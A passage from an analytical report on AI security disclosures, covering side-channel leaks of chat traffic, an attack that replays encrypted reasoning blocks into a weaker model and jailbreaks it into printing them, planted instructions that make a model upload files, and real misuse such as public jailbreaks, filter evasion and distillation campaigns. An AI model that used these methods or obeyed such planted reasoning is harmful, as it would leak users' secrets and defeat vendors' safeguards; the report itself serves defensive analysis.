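McDonald and Bar Or report that some providers declined to make changes, for various reasons, and that several never answered despite repeated messages. They name neither group. They thank Meta and the four companies that made fixes for their help, but do not mention any change by Meta. In its announcement, Microsoft praised an "industry-wide response" and named only those four companies.

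The announcement left out the other companies' names, which spared them embarrassment but kept useful information from their customers. Microsoft advised worried users to choose providers that had protected their services. But a customer of Amazon or Google could not tell from the announcement whether the provider had refused to fix the problem, had ignored the report or was still working on a fix. Listing each vendor's response separately, as the CERT Coordination Center does, would have avoided this uncertainty.

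### Padding, batching and added packets

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences. Padding adds random characters to each message, batching sends several tokens together, and packet injection mixes fake packets with the real ones. They highlighted results for GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model on which the attack was hard to stop:

| Defence | Attack score, before → after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
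| Random padding (on Azure) | 97.5% → 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Batches of five tokens (simulated) | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Packet injection (simulated) | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Padding hides the length of a single token well, but some of the randomness averages out over hundreds of packets, and the timing doesn't change. Microsoft still considered its padded service no longer at practical risk. That may be right, because a small drop in the score can mean a large drop in precision. In the main test, Azure's unpadded GPT-4o mini scored 93.4%, but its estimated precision was 2.3% when catching 10% of relevant conversations. However, McDonald and Bar Or did not publish a precision estimate for the padded service, and the estimates they did publish depend heavily on one or two false alarms.

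Batching worked much better on most of the other models in the simulation, where sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. But on live services, the attack still scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen models, which already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and 83.5% against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55. Larger batches help, but users have to wait longer for each piece of text.

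The effect of packet injection varied just as widely. When the classifier used only packet sizes, injection cut its score on Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1% but made no real difference on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In similar simulations, Zhang and colleagues tried to identify which of ten medical or legal topics a conversation was about. Adding 20% more packets did not reduce accuracy in four of six tests. When they added as many fake packets as real ones, accuracy fell below 40% in all six.

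Their results also suggest that the same padding can protect one model much better than another. With packet lengths hidden, the attack's accuracy on GPT-4o's API would fall to about 10%, no better than guessing at random among ten topics. On DeepSeek's API it would still be 73% for medical topics and 54% for legal ones. DeepSeek's model can produce up to three tokens in one step, and the number that arrive together depends partly on the text.

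A provider could hide nearly everything by sending packets of equal size at a constant rate, but this would use much more bandwidth and delay the text. If the service allows it, users can also wait and receive the complete answer at once.

### Why the first fixes were not enough

The 2024 attack needed fairly exact token lengths, so grouping a few tokens could seriously disrupt it, whereas Whisper Leak needed only a recognisable pattern. A fix that made the words hard to reconstruct could therefore still leave the subject exposed. Similarly, OpenAI's first filter against repeated words had blocked the published attack but not a close variant.

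The first fixes also left out much of the traffic. According to Zhang and colleagues, the large vendors protected their own chat websites but relied on batching for their APIs. The researchers knew of no company except Cloudflare that padded API traffic, though OpenAI had started doing so in August 2025, two months before the paper appeared. Providers were reluctant to change the format of API messages because doing so could break customers' software.

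Padding an API does not necessarily protect the people who use products built on it. If a law firm builds a chatbot on a padded API, for example, the firm's server removes the padding and may then send the unpadded tokens to its client's browser one at a time. Zhang and colleagues built such a chatbot on GPT-4o, whose API sent tokens in groups. They identified 92% of medical topics from the chatbot's traffic, compared with 73% from the API's own traffic. The API vendor can't fix this alone, and neither disclosure could reach every developer with such a chatbot.

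No one seems to have published a 2026 test of the four providers' new padding on their live services. In the closest study, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models on their own server without padding. Using only the answers' packets, they could tell which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as programming or summarising, 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Using only the size of the user's request, they were right 52% of the time, and padding only the answers would not hide that size.

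Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of AI agents, which call a model repeatedly as they work. About 85% of the time, the researchers correctly identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing. Without size information, they were still right 54% to 59% of the time, because the timing and order of the calls differed between tasks, and padding would not hide those differences.

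## How did a dismissed report about encrypted reasoning become a working attack?

In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green told OpenAI and Anthropic that customers could take an encrypted record of a model's reasoning from one conversation and reuse it in another, even one on a different account. OpenAI said it could not reproduce his results, and Anthropic saw no security implications. Green then published his findings in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), although he had not found a reliable way to read the encrypted text.

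By August, a group of European researchers had found a working attack. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) describe giving a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same vendor, which wrote it out in plain text. The attack worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also revealed passwords and personal details in chat logs that people had shared online.

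### Why vendors hide reasoning and then send it to customers

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Vendors charge for this text but usually don't show it. According to Anthropic's developer page *Thinking*, customers can see at most a summary written by a different model.

One reason for hiding the reasoning is to hinder distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's output. The reasoning is more useful for this than the answers alone. In an experiment that Panfilov and colleagues cite, a small open model scored 68.4% on a maths test after training on the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and 76.0% when the training also included an approximate reconstruction of the reasoning behind those answers.

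Vendors also have a safety reason for hiding a model's reasoning. A model may think through a dangerous subject before deciding to leave the details out of its answer. Developers are reluctant to train a model to keep its reasoning harmless, because it might learn to disguise what it is thinking, which would make it harder to monitor.

The model still needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task. If a user asks about the weather in Paris, for example, the model may pause while the customer's program looks up the temperature, then carry on. But many APIs keep no record of a conversation between requests, so the customer's program sends the whole conversation with each one. Storing the reasoning would cost the vendor money, and some customers have agreements that forbid it. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* describes one such arrangement, in which the company stores nothing after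 it returns the response.

Vendors therefore encrypt the reasoning and send it to the customer as a block of unreadable characters. The customer's program returns the block with the next request, and the vendor decrypts it for the model.

### What the encryption did not check

The vendors have not published their encryption methods, but the blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, which both hides a text and detects changes to it. In general form:

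(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, A, P)

Here P is the reasoning, K is the vendor's secret key and N is a number that should be used only once with that key. A is associated data, which stays readable. The output is the encrypted text C and a tag T. If anyone changes C, N or A, the tag no longer matches and the vendor rejects the block.

This protected the blocks from tampering but not from replay, in which someone sends an unchanged block in a new place. Green concluded that each company was probably using one key for all its customers. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the associated data did not record which user or conversation a block belonged to. A block copied from a stranger's conversation was therefore as valid as one from the customer's own.

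### Green's reports in May

Green was setting up an AI agent when an error message mentioned a signature on the model's "thinking", which led him to the blocks. He spent a weekend testing them with help from OpenAI's coding assistant. Both companies rejected altered blocks but accepted old ones, including blocks from other conversations and other accounts.

Green also showed that a model could read a replayed block. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number. When he replayed the resulting block in a new session on a different account, the model produced the same number without being asked for it.

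But Green could not make models reveal reasoning they had been told to keep secret. They mostly followed the instruction even after he moved the block to a new session. He suspected that some wording would work, and wrote that he was publishing partly so someone else could look for it.

His other finding was a way to extract a secret without replay. Suppose an application's instructions contain a secret string of 0s and 1s that the model refuses to disclose. An attacker can ask the model to do a short calculation in its reasoning if a chosen digit is 0 and a long one if it is 1, and to give the same visible answer either way. The length of the encrypted block then reveals the digit despite the encryption, much as packet sizes leaked information in Whisper Leak. The response time also reveals it. Green tested this on an eight-digit secret, with ten attempts per digit.

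Green reported both findings through the companies' bug bounty programmes. By his account, OpenAI called his report unreproducible, and he sent his test programs too late to change that. Anthropic told him it saw no security implications in replays or side channels, but might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green considered this reasonable, took the two responses as permission to publish, and posted his findings on 29 May. He gives no dates for the reports, but he had begun the project only the week before he wrote the post, so the companies probably had no more than a few days to consider them.

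Panfilov and colleagues write that "the providers" had not acknowledged any security implications. That is accurate for Anthropic's answer as Green reports it. But OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the problem, so it may not have judged how serious the problem was.

### Using a weaker model to read the blocks

Green had been trying to get secrets out of models with strong safeguards. Panfilov and colleagues instead looked for the weakest model from each vendor that could read the stronger models' blocks. Vendors train their leading models heavily not to reveal their reasoning, but often give their cheaper models less of this training. The researchers attached a strong model's block to a request to a cheap one and used a simple jailbreak to make the cheap model copy out the reasoning, so the strong model never received a suspicious request.

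In early July 2026, they tested which models could read which blocks:

| Vendor | Compatibility | Model used to read the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All six Claude models could read one another's blocks, except that only Fable 5 could read its own | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| OpenAI | Three GPT-5.6 models could read one another's blocks and those of three older models, which could read only their own | GPT-5.6 Luna |
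| Google | All six Gemini models could read one another's blocks | Gemini Robotics 1.6 |

Vendors had a legitimate reason for this compatibility, since it lets customers switch to a cheaper model mid-conversation without losing the reasoning. But the exception for Fable 5 shows that Anthropic could already restrict a model's blocks.

The attack was easiest on Claude, where one fixed request to Haiku 4.5 worked throughout the main tests. GPT-5.6 Luna was harder to attack, so the researchers had to vary their requests, try repeatedly and work around OpenAI's safeguards against distillation.

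### Was the recovered text real?

A model that is asked to copy hidden text could invent something plausible instead. The researchers had no original to compare with, but they did know its length, because the APIs report how many reasoning tokens a customer is paying for. They gave each strong model 120 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, recovered the reasoning, and fed it back to the same model to count its tokens. They then calculated:

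ratio = tokens in the recovered text / reasoning tokens reported by the API

If the recovered text has 7,900 tokens and the API reports 8,000, the ratio of recovered to reported tokens is about 0.99. A short summary would score far below 1. In a blog post on the work by Panfilov and colleagues, co-author Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Snyk reports a median ratio of 1.00 for all three vendors. Between 82% and 89% of the recovered texts were within 5% of the original length.

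A model inventing text would be unlikely to get the length right so consistently over so many problems. Matching lengths do not prove that the words match, however, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not verify every token. The recovered reasoning was also about five times as long as the vendors' summaries and sometimes contradicted the impression they gave. On one competition maths problem, Claude Opus 4.8 began by recalling the correct answer, while the summary described only the calculations.

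### What was in the public logs

Programmers and researchers often post records of their AI agent sessions on GitHub and Hugging Face, sometimes with the encrypted blocks still in them. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these sessions and decoded 315,320 blocks. They had a language model look for private information, counted what it found, and deleted the secrets.

The study's main totals are 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to access online services. Both totals include items from benchmark sessions, in which researchers test agents on set tasks. One benchmark gives the agent a fictional person's passport and payment card details, so leaking them harms nobody.

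The researchers also counted the items from genuine user sessions separately:

| Item | Number found in genuine sessions |
|---|---|
| API keys | 62 |
| Passwords | 33 |
| Access tokens | 24 |
| Private keys | 7 |
| Names | 130 |
| Postal addresses | 36 |
| Personal email addresses | 30 |
| IP addresses | 6 |

The four kinds of credential total 126, or 182 with benchmarks included. The team found 912 private items of all kinds, of which 704 came from genuine sessions.

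Anyone could have found 640 of the 704 items without decrypting anything, because they also appeared in the readable part of the same conversation. Decoding revealed only the other 64, about 9%. These are the most worrying cases because the person sharing the log could not have seen the secret or removed it. Some of these secrets may have come from the model's memory of earlier conversations. In other cases, the user may have deleted a secret from the readable text without knowing that a copy remained in a block.

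Asking an agent to clean up a log could make this worse. The model would reread the conversation and, in its encrypted reasoning, list the secrets it needed to remove.

Only 0.3% of the blocks contained private information, but 4.9% of the sessions had at least one such block. Companies' private logs probably hold more, but an attacker would first have to obtain them.

### Three other uses of the attack

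Panfilov and colleagues also showed how someone could use the flaw to copy a model's abilities, obtain forbidden information or plant hidden instructions.

Copying would be cheap, since the researchers estimated that decoding 10,000 pieces of reasoning with Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720. A competitor that took the blocks from public logs would not have to pay for the stronger model to produce them, and the vendor would see no unusual requests to that model.

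The researchers also used the recovered text to look for signs that other companies had already trained on Claude's reasoning. They gave Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the first 1% of Opus 4.8's reasoning on 30 difficult questions, then let it finish. Its answers became more like Claude's on 29 of the 30. Inkling, another open model, showed no comparable change. The result is suggestive, but the researchers say it cannot establish that Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's output. It also doesn't show that anyone had used this attack.

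To obtain forbidden information, the researchers asked Opus 4.8 to think about which cars were easy to steal but answer only with advice for manufacturers. The answer was harmless, but the reasoning they recovered described several weaknesses. This was a weak example because the best known of them had already been widely publicised, but the method could matter more with a more dangerous subject.

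The hidden instructions were a form of prompt injection. The researchers had one OpenAI model reason about sending copies of presentations to an outside website, then put the resulting block into an unrelated conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol. When they asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation, Sol wrote one that also uploaded the file to that website. In a longer test, Opus 4.7 resumed a shared research session and repeatedly uploaded its notes.

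A person who resumes someone else's session can't inspect the encrypted blocks, and neither can a filter that reads only the visible text. The model may also give the planted instruction more weight than an ordinary message because the instruction looks like the model's own earlier reasoning. These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would succeed.

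### How the vendors responded

Before publishing, Panfilov and colleagues sent the full technical details to the affected vendors, as well as to Microsoft and Hugging Face. They say that all the model providers "acknowledged the receipt" of the report and that the same attacks later stopped working, which they attribute to changes the vendors made. They do not say when they sent the report, but they ran the tests in early July and the paper was public by 11 August, so the vendors probably had less than six weeks' notice.

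In the blog post, Beurer-Kellner writes that vendors had largely fixed the flaw by checking blocks more strictly, for example by accepting a block only in its original conversation and with the model that produced it. OpenAI and Google are not known to have published their own accounts, so it is unclear whether this describes their changes.

Anthropic has described its later changes in detail. Its help article, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, acknowledges that a user could edit the conversation before a block and "get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning". It calls such editing a common and publicly documented technique for distillation, but names neither Green nor the August paper. The new rules arrived in stages with new models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*:

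- From 1 September, older models could not read blocks from Claude Fable 5.1. For new accounts, the API also checked that nothing earlier in the conversation had changed.
- From 28 September, blocks from Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked only in the account that produced them or a linked one.
- From 9 November, both the account rule and the conversation check applied to all customers using Claude Fable 5.2.

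These rules do not explain why the original attack had stopped working by August. As of December 2026, the developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, still lists blocks from Opus 4.8 and earlier models as readable by every Claude model, including Haiku 4.5, which the researchers had used to decode them. Anthropic may have blocked the attack without changing this, either by training Haiku to refuse or by filtering the requests, since it mentions improved filters against distillation.

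In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave an early estimate that the company's new methods had reduced the data taken by distillers by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the reduction as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The estimate is Anthropic's own. It covers several measures together, so it doesn't show how much the new checks on blocks contributed.

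### Tying a block to its place

The simplest fix is to put the customer's account number into the associated data. If Bob sends a block from Alice's conversation, the vendor sees that the account numbers differ and rejects it. The vendor doesn't have to store anything, and most customers wouldn't notice a change. But this doesn't stop Bob from decoding his own blocks, which is what a competitor would want to do.

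A vendor can prevent more attacks by also tying each block to the conversation before it. Panfilov and colleagues propose doing this with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the input changes at all. The fingerprint stored with block n + 1 would be:

H(user ‖ session ‖ H(τₙ ‖ s₂) ‖ s₁)

Here H is the hash function, τₙ is the reasoning in the previous block, s₁ and s₂ are extra values that make the fingerprint harder to guess, and ‖ joins the pieces. If an attacker moves a block into an invented conversation, the previous block will be different or missing, so the fingerprint will not match. The attacker could still replay a whole conversation in order, but could no longer decode a single block copied from a log.

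Anthropic's stricter check can also reject requests from honest customers whose programs shorten old messages to save space, add reminders, or try two different continuations from the same point. Developers can choose to have the API drop the affected blocks instead, but the model then loses that reasoning and may use many more tokens. Anthropic has added features for shortening conversations and changing which tools a model can use, so developers can make these common changes without failing the check.

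A strict check can break conversations that customers move between platforms if a vendor introduces it carelessly. An earlier failure had this effect for several hours on 23 January 2026, when Claude rejected valid blocks in conversations moved between Anthropic's own service and the Amazon and Google clouds. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix the platforms until the company had fixed the problem.

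Vendors could also keep the reasoning on their own servers and give customers only a random reference number, so there would be no block to copy from a log. This would require more storage and a more complicated service, and would conflict with agreements not to retain customers' data. The last objection is now weaker for Anthropic's most capable models, because customers who use them must generally let the company keep data for 30 days. In November, Anthropic began testing a feature that keeps conversations on its servers for up to an hour after their last use, though it introduced the feature to make requests smaller and faster.

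Neither approach makes the reasoning completely secret. The model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue the conversation, so a customer can still try to use prompts to make it reveal the text. Vendors also need to train models to refuse such requests, and that training can fail like any other defence against jailbreaks.

### The logs that were already public

New blocks can carry an account number, but a vendor can't add one to a block that someone downloaded from GitHub last year. To make old blocks unreadable, the vendor would have to retire the keys that encrypted them, and customers with paused work would then lose the model's reasoning too. Panfilov and colleagues suggest a transition period in which customers could prove that they owned an old conversation and have its blocks re-encrypted under the new system.

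No vendor is known to have announced retiring its old keys. Anthropic's account rule does not cover blocks from its earlier models, and its documentation still describes those blocks as readable. Old logs may therefore depend on Anthropic's filters and its models' refusals for protection, and anyone with a saved copy can keep looking for a way past both.

Deleting a public log doesn't help if others have copied it. People who shared a log with its blocks intact should replace any password or key that the agent handled, even if it never appears in the readable text. They can remove all the blocks before sharing another log. Anthropic similarly tells developers who delete a secret from a conversation to remove every block after the secret's first appearance.

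### Did the first reports justify a fix?

The companies had some good reasons for doing little in May. Green had not stolen anyone's data or found a way to extract reasoning that a model was told to protect. He told readers to keep their expectations low and wrote that the findings would not earn large bounties. Stricter checks would also have broken legitimate software. A company that rebuilt its API after every report of a possible weakness would spend a lot of time on flaws that never led to an attack.

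The companies had encrypted the reasoning because they considered it sensitive, but Green had shown that the encryption did not keep one customer's reasoning separate from another's. His social security number test was a small example of the later attack on public logs. An attacker would have needed someone else's encrypted block, but thousands of sessions containing such blocks were available online, and the companies could have found them with a search. Green advised stopping blocks from working across sessions and accounts before anyone found a serious use for them.

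His evidence was probably strong enough to justify tying blocks to accounts, which causes little trouble and would from then on have protected people who had shared their logs. The case for checking the whole conversation was weaker, because that causes developers much more trouble. The August paper supplied the missing evidence. Anthropic nevertheless introduced the conversation check first and the account rule four weeks later. Its main stated reason for the conversation check was to stop competitors from copying Claude, so it may have worried more about copying than about harm to people who had shared their logs.

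## Have attackers used the published weaknesses?

Two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, recovered Claude's hidden reasoning by moving encrypted blocks into new sessions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Matthew Green had told Anthropic in May that such blocks could be replayed. This is the closest known match between a weakness researchers disclosed and a large campaign, but Anthropic did not say when the two companies started or where they got the idea.

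No vendor is known to have traced a crime or campaign to a particular researcher's disclosure. State-linked hackers have pasted public jailbreaks into Google's Gemini, without success. Most misuse that vendors described in 2026 depended on stolen keys, fake accounts and requests that looked ordinary.

### Researchers and curious users

Researchers have often reused one another's attacks, as Dropbox's engineers did with the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT and Panfilov and colleagues did with Green's replays. They wanted to test a fix or measure a weakness, and they reported the results to the vendors.

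Members of the public have tried published methods too. Willison tested a 2023 suffix on ChatGPT and TechRadar tested Skeleton Key on Gemini, and both methods worked. Neither test harmed anyone, but an attacker could have copied the same text just as quickly.

The Telegram group linked to the fake Taylor Swift images caused harm, but nobody has shown that its members learned their methods from a researcher's disclosure.

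### Public jailbreaks on Gemini

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) examined how government-backed hackers and propaganda groups had used the Gemini web app. Hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used it, and those from Iran and China used it most. The hacking groups mostly wanted help that required no jailbreak, such as fixing code, translating text or researching a target.

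The analysts found only a "handful" of attempts to use publicly available jailbreak prompts. The hackers copied a prompt and added their own instruction at the end, such as a request for ransomware. One group asked for code to encode text from a file and write it into a program. Gemini supplied code that converted data between two common formats, but refused when the group asked for the same code in another programming language. The group also used a second public jailbreak to ask for a tool that floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Gemini refused again, and the group gave up.

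Google's study did not trace where the prompts came from or link any of them to a research disclosure. The example it printed came from GitHub, and a prompt posted there may borrow from a researcher's work.

The study provides little evidence about how well public jailbreaks work for attackers in general. Google examined activity it could connect to groups it already tracked, so it would have missed an attacker it had not identified. A vendor is also most likely to have blocked the prompts that have been public for a while.

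The same hackers did use disclosures about ordinary software. They asked Gemini about specific entries in the CVE catalogue, and an Iranian group requested a list of critical vulnerabilities from 2023. They evidently followed published security research, so ignorance of it probably doesn't explain why they used AI jailbreaks so little. They may have had little need for them.

### Storm-2139

Microsoft alleges that people in a network it calls Storm-2139 got past a vendor's safeguards. In late July 2024, the company discovered that someone was using API keys stolen from its customers to make forbidden images. It sued ten unidentified people in December.

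In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A court had already allowed the company to seize a website the network relied on, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators. No final ruling is known, so the details below are allegations.

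Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes two pieces of software. One gave users a simple page for requesting images from DALL·E. The other ran on a relay server, which passed the requests to Microsoft's Azure service with stolen keys. The defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The network also sold access and gave buyers instructions for producing such images.

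Azure can rewrite a user's prompt, which can make the request safer. The image software tried to prevent this rewriting and reported whether the content filter had rejected the prompt. Microsoft alleges that these features, combined with automated access, let the defendants work out how to evade its filters.

There is no good evidence that the network took its technique from a disclosure. SneakyPrompt, the program that researchers published in 2023, also learned from a service's refusals, but so does anyone who rewords a blocked request until it works. The complaint does not cite SneakyPrompt or any other published research.

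The stolen keys were at least as important as the prompts. Azure limits who can use its image models and can suspend customers who abuse them, but requests made with a stolen key appear under the key owner's account. Microsoft said in its announcement that the network collected exposed keys from public sources, but its complaint says the company does not know exactly how the defendants got all of them.

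### How attackers misused models in 2026

Stolen keys also appear throughout Anthropic's September report, which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. Suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group took a key from one victim and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

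Many other attackers needed no special technique because each request looked harmless. One Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Its instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators of fake social media accounts who used ChatGPT to write posts, as well as code to automate their logins.

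Some state-linked hackers still try to get around a model's refusals with prompts. Google reported in 2026 that they often tell Gemini to play an expert, such as a senior security auditor, when they want help finding software flaws. Role-play is one of the oldest ways to jailbreak a chatbot, and it cannot be traced to any one disclosure.

Criminals have also used prompt injection, which researchers had been describing for years. A Russian-speaking group planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then handed over its passwords and keys, including keys to several vendors' models. The group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days with similar techniques. It tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic does not connect the attack to any published case, but the attack shows that criminals now use prompt injection for theft.

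When a model's safeguards stopped them, some attackers switched to another model. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up on extracting cyberattack skills from Claude Fable and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. An attacker who can switch models this easily has less reason to study a published bypass.

Attacks using AI have become more serious since January 2025, when a Google study found that AI saved hackers time but didn't give them new abilities. By November of that year, Google (2025) had seen malware that used AI to change its own behaviour while running. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports that Google later identified a criminal using an exploit, probably developed with AI, for a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic describes Russian spies whose AI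 agents rebuilt their malware whenever security software detected it. Microsoft had already described part of that operation in July 2026, but the weakness it reported was in hotel Wi-Fi systems, not in an AI model.

### Copying Claude on a large scale

The campaigns most relevant to disclosure are companies' attempts to copy a competitor's model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That month, Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies to extract its models' abilities, but said it had seen no direct attacks on leading models by government-backed hackers.

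By September, Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It gave traffic figures for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Main method described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Told Claude to write out its reasoning before each answer |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Replayed encrypted reasoning in new sessions |
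| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Replayed encrypted reasoning in new sessions |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected Claude's reasoning and had Claude clean it up |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Sent its own users' conversations to Claude |

These totals include all the traffic Anthropic attributed to each company, so they don't show how many exchanges involved a replay. Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training.

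To get the reasoning, Moonshot saved the block that came with Claude's answer, opened a new session and persuaded Claude to turn the block back into text. Green's 29 May post, *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, had given no reliable way to do the last step, and Panfilov and colleagues published one only after the attack had stopped working. Moonshot and DeepSeek therefore probably worked out at least that step without help from a publication.

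They may have worked out the first half too. Anthropic reported in February, three months before Green's post, that Moonshot had already tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, but it didn't say how. If Moonshot was replaying blocks by then, the attack Green reported was already under way when Anthropic told him it saw no security implications. If Moonshot started in June, it could have got the idea from his post.

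Another company, which Anthropic does not name, tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. An attacker with that much access can find a weakness by trial and error without waiting for researchers to publish it.

Outsiders can't check these accounts because the evidence is in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Even so, Anthropic's description of the replays fits what Panfilov and colleagues independently showed was possible.

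### Why the lack of known cases proves little

Vendors decide which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as its most notable and novel, not as typical ones. Its separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity included only accounts with enough detail for a full assessment. A vendor may also have good reason to leave out the technique, since naming a jailbreak that worked could help others repeat it.

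Vendors can report only the attackers they detect. The activist who attacked European parties mixed their requests with those of the keys' real owners to avoid attention. A platform serving virologists, some with military links, reached Claude through a service that did not retain the content of requests. Attackers can also exploit some weaknesses without leaving any record with the vendor. People can switch off Stable Diffusion's filter on their own computers, and an eavesdropper who records encrypted chat traffic sends the vendor nothing.

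The public record could easily miss real cases. Suppose attackers used published jailbreaks in 20 separate campaigns, and each campaign had a 5% chance of being caught, traced to the disclosure and made public. The chance that none of them would be publicly known is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Even when a vendor catches someone using a published technique, the attacker may not have learned it from the publication. Several people had noticed ChatGPT's odd response to repeated words before the researchers published their attack. An exact copy of a long published prompt is good evidence of borrowing, but an attacker could easily think of a general idea, such as asking for something gradually or in another language, independently.

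An attacker linked to ShinyHunters appeared to collect reports submitted to HackerOne and other bug bounty programmes while preparing attacks on particular companies. The attacker also claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they extorted. The targets were ordinary companies and their software, but an attacker could use reports about AI models in the same way.

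### What data would answer the question

A vendor could search its logs for a published technique and count its weekly uses before and after publication. It would need to separate researchers and curious users from people who went on to cause harm. It would also need to count successes as well as attempts, because publication might bring many more attempts while pushing the vendor to fix the weakness.

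The vendor would also need a comparison, because it might have fixed the weakness after the private report anyway. It could use a similar technique that researchers reported at about the same time but did not publish. A rough estimate of the effect of publication would then be:

effect = (P₁ − P₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

P is the number of successful harmful uses of the published technique per week, and C is the same count for the unpublished one. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after publication.

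In an invented example, attackers try the published technique 100 times a week before publication and succeed half the time, so P₀ is 50. After publication they try it 1,000 times a week, but a fix has cut their success rate to 2%, so P₁ is 20. Successful uses of the unpublished technique fall from 50 to 40. The estimated effect is (20 − 50) − (40 − 50), or 20 fewer successful uses a week, even though attempts rose tenfold. If the fix had cut the success rate only to 20%, P₁ would be 200 and the estimated effect would be 160 more successful uses a week.

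One comparison would not settle the matter. Attackers might respond to the fix by switching to the unpublished technique, which would make publication look more helpful than it was. Researchers may also be more willing to publish weaknesses that vendors can easily fix. Vendors would have to pool results from many disclosures, ideally with an outside group checking how they classified each use.

They would also have to start counting early. According to Microsoft's complaint, Azure normally stores customers' prompts for up to 30 days. If a researcher waits 90 days after the private report to publish, the logs from before the report will be gone, and the vendor will have only whatever count it kept. For the replay attack on Claude, much of the answer depends on when Moonshot or DeepSeek first replayed a block, a date Anthropic may already have in its records.
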